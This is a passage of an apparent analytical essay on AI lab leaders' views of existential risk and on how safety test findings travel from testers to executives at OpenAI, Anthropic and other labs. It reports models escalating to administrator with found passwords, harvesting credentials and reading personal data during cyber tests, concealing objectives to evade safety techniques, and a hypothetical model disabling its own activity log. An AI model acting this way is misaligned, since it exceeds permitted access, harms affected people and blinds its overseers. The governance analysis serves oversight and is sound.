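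Musk, who runs xAI, called AI humanity's "biggest existential threat" in 2014. In 2023, he told senators that the chance of AI killing everyone was above zero, and in 2024 he estimated a "10-20% chance AI goes bad". In 2025, he said that in the long term AI would be in charge instead of humans. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay.

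Hassabis compared the risks of AI to climate change in October 2023 and to the dangers of nuclear energy in 2025, and has called deception by AI models "incredibly dangerous". But he works for Google, whose chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told a Paris summit in 2025 that the biggest risk could be missing out. Anyone judging Google needs to find out first which of the two makes the final decision on releases.

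Mark Zuckerberg of Meta is the exception. In a 2024 podcast, he described deception by AI as one of the "longer-term theoretical risks" and said Meta focused more on risks it could already see. He took bioweapons seriously, and worried most about a hostile government or an untrustworthy company gaining very strong AI. So he was more afraid of what people would do with AI than of losing control of it. Meta's chief AI scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier" two years later, and Zuckerberg's views may have changed too.

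### What Anthropic conceded to investors

Anthropic filed its prospectus with the US financial regulator on October 26, 2026, as part of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300. The risk section ran to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 when Meta went public, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Its length proves little about what Anthropic's leaders believe, because lawyers add warnings freely when doing so has no downside and leaving one out may lead to a lawsuit.

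Anthropic made headlines by saying that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It added that people hold this concern even "within our organization", and that admission matters more for judging its leaders. Executives who signed it can hardly say later that they didn't know their staff were worried.

Other passages describe how problems could arise. Anthropic's models write much of its code and carry out a growing part of its research, including safety research. As Nolan reported, the company warned that misaligned models used internally could undermine that work or introduce vulnerabilities into the training of later models. It said models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". Mills found that Anthropic also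 concedes that models may work faster than human reviewers can check them, and that their abilities may grow faster than it can develop adequate safety measures.

The passages about what has already happened are more telling than those about what could happen, because a plaintiff can check them. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic told investors it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. If the company has records that contradict this, a lawsuit over the statement could cost it a lot of money.

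The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, argues that talking about existential risk had unusually few consequences for Anthropic until it had to discuss the subject under legal liability. This is right about the facts a company reports but less persuasive about extinction, because no shareholder will sue Anthropic for overestimating the chance of it.

The opposite complaint is that Anthropic said too little. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), found that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and considerably downplays the danger to sound like a normal business. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company said little about risks to people other than investors. But a company writes a prospectus to tell investors how they might lose money, so saying little there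 about harm to other people is poor evidence that its leaders do not care about it. For the same reason, a regulator should not accept a prospectus as a substitute for a safety report.

### Why the numbers do not line up

Amodei's figure of 25 percent and Evan Hubinger's of "more than 10 percent" do not support the conclusion that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is more than twice as worried as Hubinger, its head of alignment science.

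| Speaker | Date | Figure | Outcome | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None given |
| Elon Musk | 2024 | 10–20% | AI "goes bad" | None given |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | Over 10% | AI kills all humans | Within a decade |

Amodei's outcome is much broader than Hubinger's and has no time limit. It presumably includes extinction, but it could also include a dictatorship that uses AI to hold on to power, or a pandemic that kills a tenth of humanity. To compare the two estimates, we would need to know how much of Amodei's 25 percent is the chance that everybody dies within ten years, and Amodei has not said. If it is a fifth, Amodei's figure for Hubinger's question is 5 percent, and if it is four fifths, the figure is 20 percent. Even a figure above 10 percent wouldn't show who was more worried, because Hubinger's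 "over 10 percent" has no upper limit.

Journalists sometimes make the problem worse by misstating what an estimate covers. Nolan reports Amodei's estimate as a 10 to 25 percent chance that AI destroys humanity, a narrower outcome than the one Amodei described to Axios. It is best to check such figures against the speaker's own words.

Some estimates also depend on a condition. Hubinger said that the risk from current models is low and that the concern is superintelligence, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. So his estimate already accounts for the chance that superintelligence does not arrive within the decade. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who joined OpenAI's board in September, wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, they will probably lose control of it permanently. He did not say how likely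 people are to build it that way, so his statement is not a forecast that humanity will lose control.

The dates also differ. Amodei gave the 25 percent figure before the events of summer 2026 that he said called for more caution, so his estimate may well be higher now.

A few comparisons are still valid. One can compare a leader's views on the same subject at different times. In 2023 Amodei saw little point in slowing down, but by September 2026 he wanted to slow down. That shift is real whatever number is attached to it. One can also compare people who endorsed the same text. Amodei and more than 500 other Anthropic employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", so the chief executive and those employees agreed on its modest request.

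Plain statements about the research are often easier to compare than probabilities. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic is not clearly on track to align superintelligence is close to Pachocki's verdict on the whole industry, so a senior leader at one lab and a senior researcher at another roughly agree that the problem remains unsolved. Amodei wrote in November that it is possible to build AI safely and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That doesn't contradict Hubinger, since safe AI can be possible without anyone being on track to build it. But the emphasis is very different, and a director of Anthropic could usefully ask Amodei and Hubinger together what being on track would look like.

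This evidence doesn't show whether leaders are generally more worried than staff. Marks's remark about seniority may be true, but the public estimates can't confirm or refute it.

### The charge that the alarm is marketing

Critics suspect that leaders talk up the danger to raise their companies' value or to win rules that keep out smaller rivals. Hubinger's post appeared weeks before a stock market listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion, and some readers saw it as calculated fear marketing, Axios reported.

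Several leaders gave the same warnings before they had AI products to sell. Musk's warning dates from 2014 and Altman's from 2015, and Amodei was researching AI's risks by 2016, years before Anthropic existed. They are therefore unlikely to have invented the fear to promote their current products. This history is weaker evidence of what they believe now, since people can stop believing something and keep saying it. Even the early warnings were useful to those who made them, because a founder who wanted Musk's money in 2015 had a strong incentive to express concern about extinction.

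Some executives with a great deal to gain from excitement about AI have played down the danger, which also counts against the theory. Zuckerberg is one. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI models run on, brushed aside such fears in a 2023 magazine profile. If fear helped sell AI, we would expect both men to encourage it. A critic could answer that fear would help Anthropic but not Nvidia, because only Anthropic competes on being the safe choice.

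Altman's record is consistent with both sincere belief and commercial motives. He sounded most afraid when OpenAI was small and reassured people once it was large, which is the reverse of what a simple marketing theory predicts. But a chief executive with a popular product and an interest in avoiding licensing also has commercial reasons to sound calm. It is equally possible that Altman became more optimistic for a while because of something he learned from watching the models.

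Amodei's proposals are harder to dismiss as advertising, because part of the plan could hurt Anthropic. In September, he committed the company to giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, whatever its competitors did. Those evaluators could embarrass the company. The rest of the plan is weak evidence of sacrifice. It depends on other companies or governments joining in, and Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

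Mowshowitz reads the prospectus to mean that recursive self-improvement is Anthropic's core business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. A speed limit on AI development that applied only to Anthropic would hurt it badly. A limit on everyone might suit whichever company was ahead when it took effect, and Karpf points out that Anthropic was ahead when Amodei called for a slower race. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself at all, even assuming that Amodei's concern is genuine. This is sensible, because a sincere person can still propose rules that happen to favour their own company.

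Lobbying is another test of what leaders believe, because a leader can call for rules in public and pay lobbyists to oppose them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accused tech companies of having done this for years and cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in states including Massachusetts. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly describes Anthropic as opposing independent agencies, whistleblower protections and enforcement before harm occurs, while presenting itself as a supporter of strong oversight. A company can reasonably oppose a badly written bill, but if its leaders call for audits in public and its lobbyists object to every bill that would require them, the lobbying is the better guide to what the company wants.

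On balance, the marketing theory explains when and how forcefully leaders speak better than it explains why they became afraid. Amodei's September essay appeared within a week of Coxon's resignation, when Anthropic badly needed to look responsible, but the fear is much older. The simplest reading of Amodei, Musk and Pachocki is that they believe the general risk is serious and also know that saying so can be useful. Altman's current view is harder to determine.

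### Whether executives are out of touch

None of this settles the complaint that employees made to Axios in November, since a leader can fear extinction and still not know about a particular test result. But the public record contains some evidence that these leaders knew at least some of their companies' bad news. Pachocki discussed results from OpenAI's own monitoring tests. Amodei described the attack on Hugging Face in detail, mentioned similar but milder incidents at Anthropic, and changed position partly because of them. Whoever signed Anthropic's prospectus was signing an account of what four of its models had done.

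But the companies had chosen to discuss these incidents publicly, whereas the employees who spoke to Axios were worried about internal models.

Leaders might well see more than their staff, partly because they receive results from every team. Suppose one group notices that a model can tell when it is being tested, another that it has begun to write out less of its reasoning, and a third that it has tried passwords nobody gave it. Each finding might look minor to the group that made it, and only someone who had all three would be alarmed. Leaders also hear from officials, who may share intelligence about attacks or foreign rivals that employees cannot see. And they deal with other companies, as when OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 others jointly warned that time was running out to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on critical infrastructure.

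There are equally good reasons why leaders might see less than their staff. Most of what reaches a chief executive is a summary, which leaves things out. Leaders also have little time. In October 2026, Anthropic's leaders were preparing an enormous share sale and fighting the Pentagon in court, and they had committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing power. A chief executive who works 70 hours a week and spends a tenth of that time on safety has seven hours to cover all the models and dangers, while a tester may spend the whole week on just one of them.

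Founders also tend to be optimists, because starting a company takes optimism. Amodei started Anthropic on the theory that a careful company at the front of the field could make the whole industry safer, and wrote in November that its record "validates the overall strategy". That may be true, but he would find it painful to conclude otherwise, because it would mean that founding the company had been a mistake. A junior tester who reads the same log has much less at stake.

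A director or regulator can learn more from a ten-minute conversation than from all of the essays. They should ask the chief executive, without notes or aides, which test result from the past month was the most worrying, then ask the test team the same question separately. If the answers differ, they should ask whether the chief executive had heard of the result the testers chose, to tell a difference in belief from a lack of awareness.

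## Tracing the official route from a test result to the chief executive

In the invented example from earlier, a tester sees a new model switch off its own activity log in four of fifty runs. Each company has published rules on what should happen next. An investigator can use these rules to work out which reports and approvals should exist and ask for them by name, though the rules don't prove that anyone followed them.

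### At OpenAI

OpenAI's main rules are in its *Preparedness Framework*, whose latest published version dates from April 2025. The company was preparing a new version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI had expected to revise the framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it rated Astra Critical under the old version on September 1.

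Someone first has to decide what kind of result this is. The framework tracks three categories of dangerous ability, each with a High and a Critical threshold: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Switching off a log fits none of them. OpenAI lists "undermining safeguards" as a research category, meaning it studies the behaviour but has set no threshold for it. The finding has an automatic consequence only if the model has also reached High or Critical in a tracked category, in which case its safeguards must hold up even when it behaves this way.

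The finding could also fall under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to satisfy Californian and European law and covers some risks from models that get around oversight inside the company. An employee's report can also trigger OpenAI's incident response plan. So the same four runs could be classified as a remark about the model's abilities, a problem for its safeguards, or an incident. The person who makes this important decision is probably one of the most junior people on the route.

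Every model that the *Preparedness Framework* covers goes through automated tests before release. OpenAI chooses in advance the scores that would suggest a model has crossed a threshold. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available, because an attacker would look for the same advantages. The scores go into a Capabilities Report, along with "any noteworthy observations that should affect interpretation". The framework doesn't name an author or editor for this report, or give the tester a right to see the final text. The author may therefore leave out our tester's four runs out of fifty if they don't seem noteworthy.

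The report goes to the SAG. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a threshold or ask for a "deep dive", which may involve outside experts or laboratory studies. A deep dive would make sense here, because fifty runs are too few to measure how often the model does this. Four in fifty is 8 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 2 to 19 percent. At those rates, if employees started 10,000 similar runs a day, between 200 and 1,900 would have incomplete logs.

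A second document, the Safeguards Report, sets out the ways severe harm could happen, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains, and any limitations of the information. The SAG then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or recommends changes. OpenAI wants the SAG's requests to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". This is understandable, since one request could hold up hundreds of people, but it puts a member who wants a long delay at a disadvantage.

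The safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. When this version of the framework came out, ailabwatch called it clearly better than the previous one in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*. But it objected that OpenAI had not specified how much assurance it needed, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is fair, because two SAG members could read the same report, disagree about releasing the model, and both be following the rules.

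The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can accept whatever risk remains. OpenAI's leaders also appoint the SAG's members for one-year terms and choose its chair, who makes the final decisions within the group. The leaders can decide without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster". The board's safety committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. Afterwards, the tester may request a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendation, but has to know to ask, and OpenAI may withhold highly sensitive material.

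This process should leave detailed records. Besides the original logs and the two reports, OpenAI has promised to document the SAG's decision and reasoning. The *Frontier Governance Framework* also requires a written justification for accepting a risk, including the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate it. An investigator should check whether any of those conditions later occurred and, if so, whether anyone reopened the decision.

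The route can be fast. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in Astra. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, using test results from the previous few days. But a cybersecurity result is the easiest kind for this system to handle, because it has a published threshold and an obvious place in the report. Even in this case, OpenAI did not say who decided to slow Astra down, as The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) pointed out.

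In November 2026, OpenAI described further checks in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A model and its safeguards must pass one safety review before employees use the model and another before release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*. Before employees get the model, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions, so the log finding would probably come up then.

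Some warnings now go out without a write-up. If a research model reaches the internet, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work. Nobody can tone down these alerts, but they only work for behaviour that someone thought to look for.

### At Anthropic

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026 and dropped an earlier commitment to pause. GovAI explained that the first version had tied each level of ability to the protections it required. The new one relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which the company argues that the overall danger from its models is acceptable or explains why it isn't. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi called flexibility the policy's "fundamental design principle". Version 3.4 has been in effect since July.

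At Anthropic, our tester's finding should first come up in the review before internal deployment. The April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the company's published report on the model and its tests, describes a 24-hour alignment review at this stage. In a day, reviewers can count how often a model switches off its log, but they probably can't find out why.

The finding would then become evidence for the next Risk Report. Anthropic's August 2026 report divides its argument about dangerous misalignment into eight numbered claims. One is that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and another is that the company's protections would probably limit any catastrophic harm from it. The log finding would weaken both, because those protections include monitoring how the models behave inside the company, and a model without a log is harder to monitor. Separating the claims lets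 a reader see which one a finding affects. But the report runs to 186 pages, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026), and a tester's result could easily take up only half a sentence.

Bad news does sometimes change the conclusions. SC Media reported that Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents involving its models. But Anthropic had already disclosed some of those incidents, so it could hardly have left them out. A finding that nobody outside the company knew about would be a better test.

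Several kinds of reviewers can also contest Anthropic's write-ups. Its 2025 pilot report on the risk that its models would commit sabotage included critical reviews by its Alignment Stress-Testing team and by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The August 2026 report contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model. Claude may well find a flaw in the argument, but it is not an independent reviewer, since the argument is about whether people can trust models like Claude. In April, Anthropic also gave the LTBT the power to request an outside review and approve the reviewers.

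A reviewer who sees only the draft report can check its reasoning but may not notice what it omits. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving METR "employee-like access" and that METR would publish its results. With that access, METR could look for the four runs in the original records and check whether the report mentions them. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a similar pilot that began in November with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that pilot appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised.

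The Responsible Scaling Officer is the executive in charge of making the policy work. In the policy's May 2025 version, Anthropic committed to keeping the post and letting staff report possible breaches to the officer anonymously. Under that version, the chief executive and the officer decided together whether a model could go ahead, and had to share their decision with the board and the LTBT before proceeding. The officer also interpreted the policy and made sure the work had enough resources.

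Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took the post in October 2024. As a founder, he understands the research and can easily reach the chief executive. But he also owns a large stake in the company, and as chief science officer he is partly checking his own work when he approves models.

A rating in a Risk Report is separate from the decision to release a particular model, so an investigator should ask for the release approval itself. They should check who signed it, when, and whether the documents given to the signer included the log finding.

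### What the other companies disclose

Four other companies published frameworks in 2025: Google DeepMind (*Frontier Safety Framework*), Meta (*Frontier AI Framework*), xAI (*Risk Management Framework*) and Microsoft (*Frontier Governance Framework*). The table uses those versions, so anyone judging one of these companies should check for later changes.

| Company | Who tests and writes up | Who can contest the write-up | Who recommends | Who decides | Who hears afterwards |
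| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Company testers; author of the report undisclosed | The SAG, by asking for more tests | The SAG | Chief executive or a designee | Board committee; employees who request a summary |
| Anthropic | Company testers and the Risk Report's authors | Internal and outside reviewers | Authors and reviewers, through the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (2025 rule) | Board, LTBT and, with redactions, the public |
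| Google DeepMind | Company testers, sometimes with outsiders | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Internal councils, such as the AGI Safety Council | Government, if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk |
| Meta | Internal and outside researchers | Senior decision-makers | Undisclosed | Senior decision-makers, unnamed | Undisclosed |
| xAI | Company testers; author undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Law enforcement, in an emergency |
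| Microsoft | Company testers; author undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unnamed staff, in a written case for release | Executive officers or their delegates | Internal audit and the board, as part of general oversight |

Google DeepMind names several councils that might approve a plan, so it is hard to tell in advance which one will. xAI assigns "risk owners" to particular dangers, but a risk owner may not have the power to stop a release. A regulator examining either company should first ask for the name of the person who approved its latest model.

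### One safety team or several

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) reported that OpenAI advertised in December 2025 for a head of preparedness to lead the strategy and execution of its preparedness framework. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February. According to the August report in the Financial Times, OpenAI broke up the preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the company's models had attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks.

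In its denial, OpenAI said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Engadget apologised for its original story in *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) and said the only change was that Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Next Web noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

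The two accounts agree that different people are responsible for different dangers, and differ on whether those people still form a team. For our tester, the loss of a single head of preparedness may matter more than that dispute. A model that switches off its log is not a biological danger, and it may not look like a matter for the cybersecurity or self-improvement leads either. A head of preparedness would have been the obvious person to tell. Now either one of the three leads has to take up the finding, or it has to go to Jain, who also oversees all of OpenAI's other safety work.

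Companies have good reason to put analysts beside engineers. The Next Web observed that a central team can become a place where warnings are filed and forgotten, and that its members are not the people closest to the models. An analyst who sits with the engineers may hear about the log at lunch and get someone to investigate that afternoon. But that analyst shares the engineers' deadline and perhaps their boss. A central team can object more easily and can notice that two models have the same fault, but it may hear about problems too late.

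A company could both place analysts in each team and send a copy of every finding to a small central group. This duplicates some work, but the added expense is small for a company that spends billions on training. The public facts don't show whether OpenAI's arrangement is worse than the one it replaced. A director could find out by picking a few findings that don't fit any category and asking who took charge of them.

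The head of safety's place in the reporting line also matters. In July, OpenAI moved safety back into its research division, and Johannes Heidecke, then head of safety, left. A head of safety inside research learns early what the company plans to train and may be able to change the training itself, which can work better than adding a safeguard later. But the head of research, who wants the next model finished, may then be the first executive to read a warning about it. If the head of safety reports directly to the chief executive, one fewer person can soften the warning. It is probably best to keep the head of safety close to research, with the right to brief the chief executive without anyone's permission.

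### Advice or veto

Because the SAG can only advise, the chief executive is responsible for the outcome and cannot blame a committee if overruling the SAG proves to be a mistake. A group with the power to block might also use it too often, because it would be blamed for a disaster but would not suffer from a delay. However, a chief executive faces few consequences for overruling the SAG, and its members depend on the company's leaders for reappointment every year.

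In September, OpenAI proposed vetoes over large training runs. These would protect against one timid manager. Suppose four managers each have a veto, and each would object to a dangerous run half the time. If they judged independently, at least one would object 94 percent of the time. But if all four rely on a safety document that leaves out the log finding, that finding won't lead any of them to object.

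A veto can also shift pressure onto the people who write that document. When advice is binding, an executive can no longer ignore it and so has more reason to influence the write-up or to appoint managers who rarely object. A company that introduces a veto should therefore also let testers see the final text and attach a dissent.

An easier alternative is to require the chief executive to give written reasons for overruling the SAG and send them to the board before the model goes ahead. If those reasons show that the chief executive agreed with the SAG's judgement but proceeded anyway, the board has a written record of a gap in action.

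### Three lines of defence

None of these arrangements checks whether the route itself is working. Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, addressed that problem in *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023), which applies a model common in banking to AI companies. The first line is the people who build and run the product and are responsible for its risks. The second is specialists who advise and challenge them. The third is internal audit, a department independent of management that checks whether the first two lines are doing their jobs.

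At OpenAI, the engineers training a model would be the first line, and the central safety staff and the SAG would be the second. An analyst who joins an engineering team and reports to its manager has in effect moved from the second line to the first. This may help the engineers, but it leaves fewer people to challenge them. The *Preparedness Framework* provides for security audits, but not for an internal audit team to check the whole route from test to decision. Microsoft placed its framework under the oversight of its existing internal audit department.

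Schuett argued for such a department in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). It would report directly to the board, giving directors a source of information that executives did not control, and it could be a contact point for whistleblowers. Schuett conceded that audits slow a company down, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that auditors are useful only if they can recognise bad practice. The last problem is serious in AI, where few people could tell a badly designed test from a good one, and most of them already work for the companies. Having three lines does not guarantee safety either, since many banks had them before the 2008 financial crisis.

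Still, part of the job needs little expertise. An auditor could pick twenty test results at random and follow each from the original log to the papers the chief executive received, noting every caveat that disappeared. If one result in ten loses an important caveat, a sample of twenty has an 88 percent chance of including at least one such result, compared with 41 percent for a sample of five. The auditor would need access to the original logs, because a sample taken from the finished reports would miss any result left out of them.

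### When the test is a survey of staff

Sometimes the evidence at the start of the route is staff opinion. Until February 2026, Anthropic's policy required it to judge whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, and to meet extra safety requirements if it could. Models were doing so well on automated tests that Anthropic could no longer answer this from the scores alone, so it also asked its staff.

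The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes one of these surveys. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could be a "drop-in replacement" for a junior researcher in their field. Eleven thought this unlikely even with three months of work on the tools around the model. Three thought it likely with that work, and two thought the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more alarming answers. Several of them had also said things that seemed inconsistent with those answers, such as that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic reported that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection about what the model could do. None of the five answers still counted as evidence that the model had reached the threshold.

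The follow-up probably corrected some misunderstandings. "Replacement" is a vague word, and someone who doubts that a model can manage a week's work presumably doesn't think it can replace a colleague. But Anthropic described contacting only the employees whose answers pointed towards more safety requirements, so the follow-up could only lower the number of such answers.

Suppose four of 16 employees believe the model meets the threshold. One of them misreads the question and answers no, while two of the other 12 misread it and answer yes, so the first count is five. If the company questions only those five, it corrects the two mistaken yeses and gets three. If it questions everyone, it also corrects the mistaken no and gets the right count of four.

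Follow-up questions may also pressure employees to change their answers. An employee who gets a message from the company about an unusual answer may reasonably conclude that it was wrong. Those who are unsure may give way, especially if they know that a yes could delay a release. This can happen even if the person asking only wants to understand the answer. The published result would look the same whether the five had been confused or had felt outnumbered.

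In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview two months later, Anthropic reported a survey of 18 people. One thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of further work. This time Anthropic did not follow up with them, but wrote that it suspected the numbers would fall if it did. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the answers as first given. But employees who read its comment will also know that it expected follow-up conversations to lower people's estimates of the model's ability.

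Small samples are another weakness. Even if Anthropic had chosen 16 employees at random and all had said no, as many as 17 percent of the staff could plausibly have disagreed. Heavy users of the model give better-informed answers, but they may also be unusually enthusiastic about it or unusually aware of its faults. The threshold for automated AI research had changed by Anthropic's August report, so a later survey may not be comparable with these.

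A fairer procedure would take Anthropic about a day. Before the survey, it would define "replace" in writing, with examples of tasks. Someone with no stake in the release, such as an outside evaluator, would then ask everyone the same follow-up questions, including those who answered no. Respondents would give their final answers anonymously, and Anthropic would publish in the system card the counts from before and after the follow-up questions, along with the reasons people gave for changing their minds.

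## Why warnings weaken on the way up

In January 1986, the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

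### Where Feynman's numbers came from

Feynman drew on interviews with managers and engineers at NASA's Marshall centre, engineers at Rocketdyne, which built the main engines, and an outside consultant. He also used a count by Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, who found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Many of the failures occurred on early flights of new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer estimate for a mature rocket. He thought special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but 1 in 1,000 was probably unachievable.

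NASA's managers had not counted anything. In a 1985 document, NASA argued that because the Shuttle carried people, "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0", and preferred "engineering judgment" to numerical probabilities. Feynman could not tell whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be.

The engineers also disagreed widely with each other, which people who retell the story often leave out. Engineers at Rocketdyne, which had built the main engines, put the chance of a failure of those engines alone at 1 in 10,000. Marshall's engineers put it at 1 in 300, and the consultant at 1 or 2 in 100. Rocketdyne's estimate was less than a thirtieth of Marshall's, so rank alone doesn't explain who was optimistic.

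The Shuttle flew 110 more times before NASA retired it in 2011, and one of those flights was lost when Columbia broke up on re-entry in 2003. The chance of losing at least one Shuttle in 110 flights was about 1 in 900 at the managers' odds and about two in three at the engineers' odds. The loss of Columbia makes the managers' figure very hard to defend, although one accident isn't enough to tell odds of 1 in 100 from 1 in 50, and NASA had redesigned the boosters after Challenger.

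Feynman suggested that managers may have exaggerated the Shuttle's reliability to keep government money coming, or may have sincerely believed their figure, which would show an "almost incredible lack of communication" with their engineers. They would have been unaware of the risk only in the second case.

Feynman also described how NASA got used to erosion in the boosters' rubber seals, called O-rings. Because earlier flights with eroded seals had returned safely, officials treated the erosion as acceptable. On one flight, hot gas eroded a seal to a third of the depth at which seals failed in tests, and officials called this a safety factor of three. He objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under normal load, the bridge has no safety factor. An AI company could make the same mistake with the tester's finding,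 described earlier, that a model switched off its activity log in four of fifty runs. If the previous model did this too and nothing terrible happened, someone will probably classify the result as "known behaviour".

### Reluctance to pass on bad news

In 1970, the psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser ran an experiment in which each volunteer heard an experimenter say that another participant, who was out of the room, should phone home about some good news or, in other sessions, some bad news. The experimenters then left, and an actor playing the missing participant walked in. All but one of the 36 volunteers mentioned the message, but while 82 percent of those with good news said it was good, only 26 percent of those with bad news said it was bad.

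Rosen and Tesser called people's reluctance to pass on bad news the mum effect. In their study, nearly everyone passed something on, but most of those with bad news left out the important part. A tester does much the same by telling a manager "you might want to glance at the logs" without saying what is wrong.

People seem to hold back bad news even when they will never meet the recipient. For *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, researchers left postcards on public transport in Paris, Madrid, London, Geneva and Frankfurt, as if someone had lost them. Finders returned more cards with good news than with bad, but only when the message was important, and not in Madrid. If the same happens at work, people may be most reluctant to pass on bad news when it is important.

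People can hold back bad news out of kindness. In an experiment with 309 people, *It's More Than Self-Presentation* found that messengers were most reluctant to share news when it was bad, whether the recipient contacted them in person, by text or by email. Their behaviour fitted a fear of upsetting the recipient better than a fear of looking bad. Writing may still help once someone has decided to speak. In an experiment described in INFORMS's *Delivering Bad News by E-Mail Is More Accurate, Less Painful, Study Suggests* (1999), people who had to point out students' mistakes distorted the criticism less in computer messages than in person or by telephone. This is a good reason to send the tester's own written words upwards instead of relying on a manager to describe them in a meeting.

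None of these volunteers was reporting to a boss. Testers are paid to find faults, which may make them less shy about reporting them, but they also have careers to consider. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) reviewed older research in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* and concluded that employees filter bad news most when they want promotion and distrust their supervisor, though the evidence is inconsistent.

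A softened report leaves little trace, so clear public examples from AI companies are scarce. The complaint that executives are out of touch may be one example. It became public because employees told Mills, a reporter. A director could ask how many employees have told an executive the same thing.

### Deciding that it is risky or useless to speak

Morrison and Milliken (2000) argued in *Organizational silence* that silence can spread through a whole organisation as employees watch what happens to colleagues who raise problems and come to share the belief that speaking up is dangerous or pointless. NYU Stern's *Sounds of Silence* cites a survey of 845 line managers in which only 29 percent of first-level supervisors thought their organisation encouraged people to express opinions openly.

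Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 full-time employees from consulting, finance, pharmaceuticals and other industries to find out why people keep quiet at work. Thirty-four had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. One man described holes in the research process at his non-profit and said, "we generally don't say anything to the directors of the projects".

| Reason for staying silent | Share of the 40 who gave it |
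| --- | --- |
| Fear of a label such as "troublemaker" | 30% |
| Fear of damaging a working relationship | 27.5% |
| Speaking would change nothing | 25% |
| Fear of punishment, such as losing a job or promotion | 22.5% |
| Worry about harming someone else | 20% |

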